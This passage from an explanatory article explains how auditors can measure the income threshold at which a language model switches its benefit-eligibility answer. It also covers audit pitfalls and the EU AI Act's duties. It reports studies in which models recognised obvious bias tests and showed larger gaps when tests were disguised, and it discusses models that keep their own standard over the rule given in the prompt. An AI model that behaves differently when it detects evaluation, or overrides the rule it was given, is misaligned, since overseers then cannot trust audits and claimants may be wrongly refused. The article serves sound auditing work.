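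With a thousand answers, the auditor could locate the first model's switching point to within about £22. For the second model, it would be better to find roughly where the answers change and then test incomes £10 or less apart near that point.

### Adding £400 of disability costs

The auditor can now add £400 of monthly disability costs to every case and repeat the test. A model that deducts the costs in full will treat an income of £1,600 as it previously treated £1,200. In the formula, a rises from 12 to 16 and b stays the same.

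| New switching point | What the model seems to do with the £400 |
|---|---|
| £1,200 | Ignores it |
| £1,400 | Counts half of it |
| £1,600 | Counts all of it |
| £1,750 | Counts all of it, and something else as well |

A result of £1,750 might mean that the model gives extra weight to disability itself, perhaps on the assumption that the claimant can't leave the house. To check, the auditor could describe a disability with no extra costs. A result of £1,600 is also ambiguous, because some models might deduct anything a claimant spends. Replacing the disability costs with £400 of car payments would show whether this one does.

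Which result is right depends on the council's rule. If the rule deducts disability costs, the model should switch at £1,600. If the rule uses income before any deductions, the model should switch at £1,200, and can add a separate note that deducting the costs would have changed the result.

### Whether the model follows the standard it has been given

To test for deference, the auditor puts a rule in the prompt and then changes it. Suppose a model's answer switches at £1,350 when the prompt names no threshold. The auditor could compare its answers under two named thresholds, both for income before deductions.

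| Threshold in the prompt | A model that follows the rule | A model that keeps its own standard | A model that compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200 | £1,200 | £1,350 | £1,275 |
| £1,500 | £1,500 | £1,350 | £1,425 |

If the auditor tested only a threshold of £1,350, all three would pass, so the named thresholds should be far from the model's default. A run with no threshold is still useful, because a model that defers should respond with a question about who sets the threshold instead of supplying one.

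The same test works for standards that don't use money. If the council's rule is that everyone should be able to go out at least once a week, the auditor can vary the number of outings and find the number at which the answer switches. Income should then stop affecting the answer. If income has no effect, b will be close to zero and a/b will be meaningless, so the auditor should look at b itself.

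Besides the threshold, the auditor has to find out how the model weighs people below it. To test this, the auditor can return to the earlier case of P, who is just below the line, and Q, who is far below it, and ask whether to give 10 to Q or 10 to each of several people like P. The auditor then raises the number of people like P until the model changes its answer. The answer changes at two people if the model adds up shortfalls and at 44 if it adds up their squares. A model that only counts how many people are below the line chooses P over Q even when there is just one person like P.

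The auditor should also repeat the main test in different words and for different users. The system should give an official, the claimant and the claimant's daughter the same answer about whether the claimant qualifies under a published rule, though its tone and the help it offers might differ. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) uses a similar design to study mental health advice, giving 41 models the same 19 cases, written from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or the person seeking help. Some versions of the auditor's test should include pressure, such as an official who has a favourite, because Shi and colleagues found that persuasive cues can shift how models allocate work.

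### How an audit can mislead

The format of an audit can affect its result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 written requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured ethnic minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five newer models. They didn't find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference. The reversal may be specific to Lukk's charity appeals. But applications to a hardship fund resemble charity appeals more than they resemble job applications, so an auditor of such a fund should test both formats.

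Models may also behave differently when a request is recognizable as a test. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally, and the racial gap averaged $36. When the requests also differed in other ways, which disguised the purpose, the gap was $121. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such requests were for. Without a hint, the models identified the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time and the disguised ones 2%.

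This doesn't prove that the models were hiding a preference. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so they may treat otherwise identical applications alike. But an auditor can't learn much from a comparison that always ends in a tie. A switching-point test is partly disguised because each conversation contains only one case. Auditors could disguise it further by varying the names and irrelevant details, or by changing the incomes in real files after removing personal information.

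Vohra and Ravikiran recommend three precautions, which would apply to a benefits audit like this:

- Use several formats. The auditor should ask for yes-or-no decisions, ratings and rankings, and change the order of claimants in each ranking. Candidates whom Vohra and Ravikiran listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference they found.
- Plant a known error. The auditor could secretly instruct a copy of the system to count half of all disability costs. If the test doesn't then find a switching point near £1,400, it isn't sensitive enough.
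- Check that every group gets the same cases. In one of their own tests, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. The difference almost vanished once they allowed for the fact that the Black and white applicants had different applications.

Lukk's largest effect concerned blame, not race. The models gave more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as losing a job after weak sales, than to people who could be blamed for it, such as someone fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Members of the public tend to make the same distinction, but a council's rule may not. An auditor can run the switching-point test on both kinds of claimant. If the switching point is £1,200 for the first and £1,050 for the second, the model has added a rule about blame that the council never adopted.

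Han and colleagues argue that users should be able to see the criterion a model applies. A council could make it visible by publishing its rule next to the switching points the auditor found, and repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's *Recital 58* explains that this is because claimants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities.

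The European Commission's *Essential Services* has examples of what counts:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Decides which applications for income support come first | Yes |
| Flags applications for a person to check for errors or fraud | Yes |
| Chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | Yes |
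| Chatbot that only looks up facts for a caseworker, such as a claimant's age | No |
| Translates applications | No |

A model that picks claims for review, as the UK's does, would probably be high-risk if an EU government used it. So would a model that recommends to an official whether A or B should get a payment, even if the official makes the final decision. A model that compares reforms for a minister seems to fall outside this category because it doesn't evaluate an individual's eligibility, although the model's choice of standard is least constrained in this use. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

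Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, use data of adequate quality, allow for human oversight, document how the system meets the requirements and monitor it after release. Public bodies that use such a system to decide on benefits must assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties don't specify where a government should set a threshold, and they don't mention switching points. But an authority would find it hard to show that people can oversee a system if it didn't know which threshold the system applies.

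Invented cases also have a legal advantage, because an auditor who makes up claimants with disability costs doesn't need anyone's medical records. Providers may use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to look for bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that took effect in July, postponed them for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the 16-month delay leaves the content of the duties unchanged. Systems already in use by that date don't have to comply straight away unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An office that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore have almost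 three years to comply.

### Who could act on a failed audit

The office that uses the model can act first, by correcting the instructions, going back to human assessment or demanding a fix from the supplier. It should also reopen past cases. If the audit shows that the model ignored disability costs that the rule deducts, the office can search for refused claimants whose incomes fall below the line only once those costs are deducted.

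Once the EU duties apply, national market surveillance authorities will supervise most benefit systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, will supervise the provider when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. A benefit office that buys such a system will still answer to its national authority. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can order a company to give it access to a system, inspect the company's premises, require changes and impose fines. If a company doesn't cooperate, the daily penalty can reach 5% of its average daily turnover.

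National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. This would help a regulator that suspects that a model disadvantages disabled people.

However, a failed audit won't always show a breach of the AI Act. A provider could have good documentation and careful human oversight, and its model could still change its decision at £1,350 when the legal threshold is £1,200. Benefit law would then cover the claimants it wrongly refused or paid. Those it refused could appeal or go to court, as campaigners did in South Africa over automated bank checks, and the audit would be part of their evidence.

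Outside groups can sometimes audit a system themselves. VoxDev suggests a charity could audit a proposed policy without the policymakers' permission and present the results at a public hearing. With a language model, the charity could run the switching-point test if it knew which model the office used and what instructions the office had given the model. If the office keeps either secret, the charity can test only the model's default, which may differ from what claimants face.
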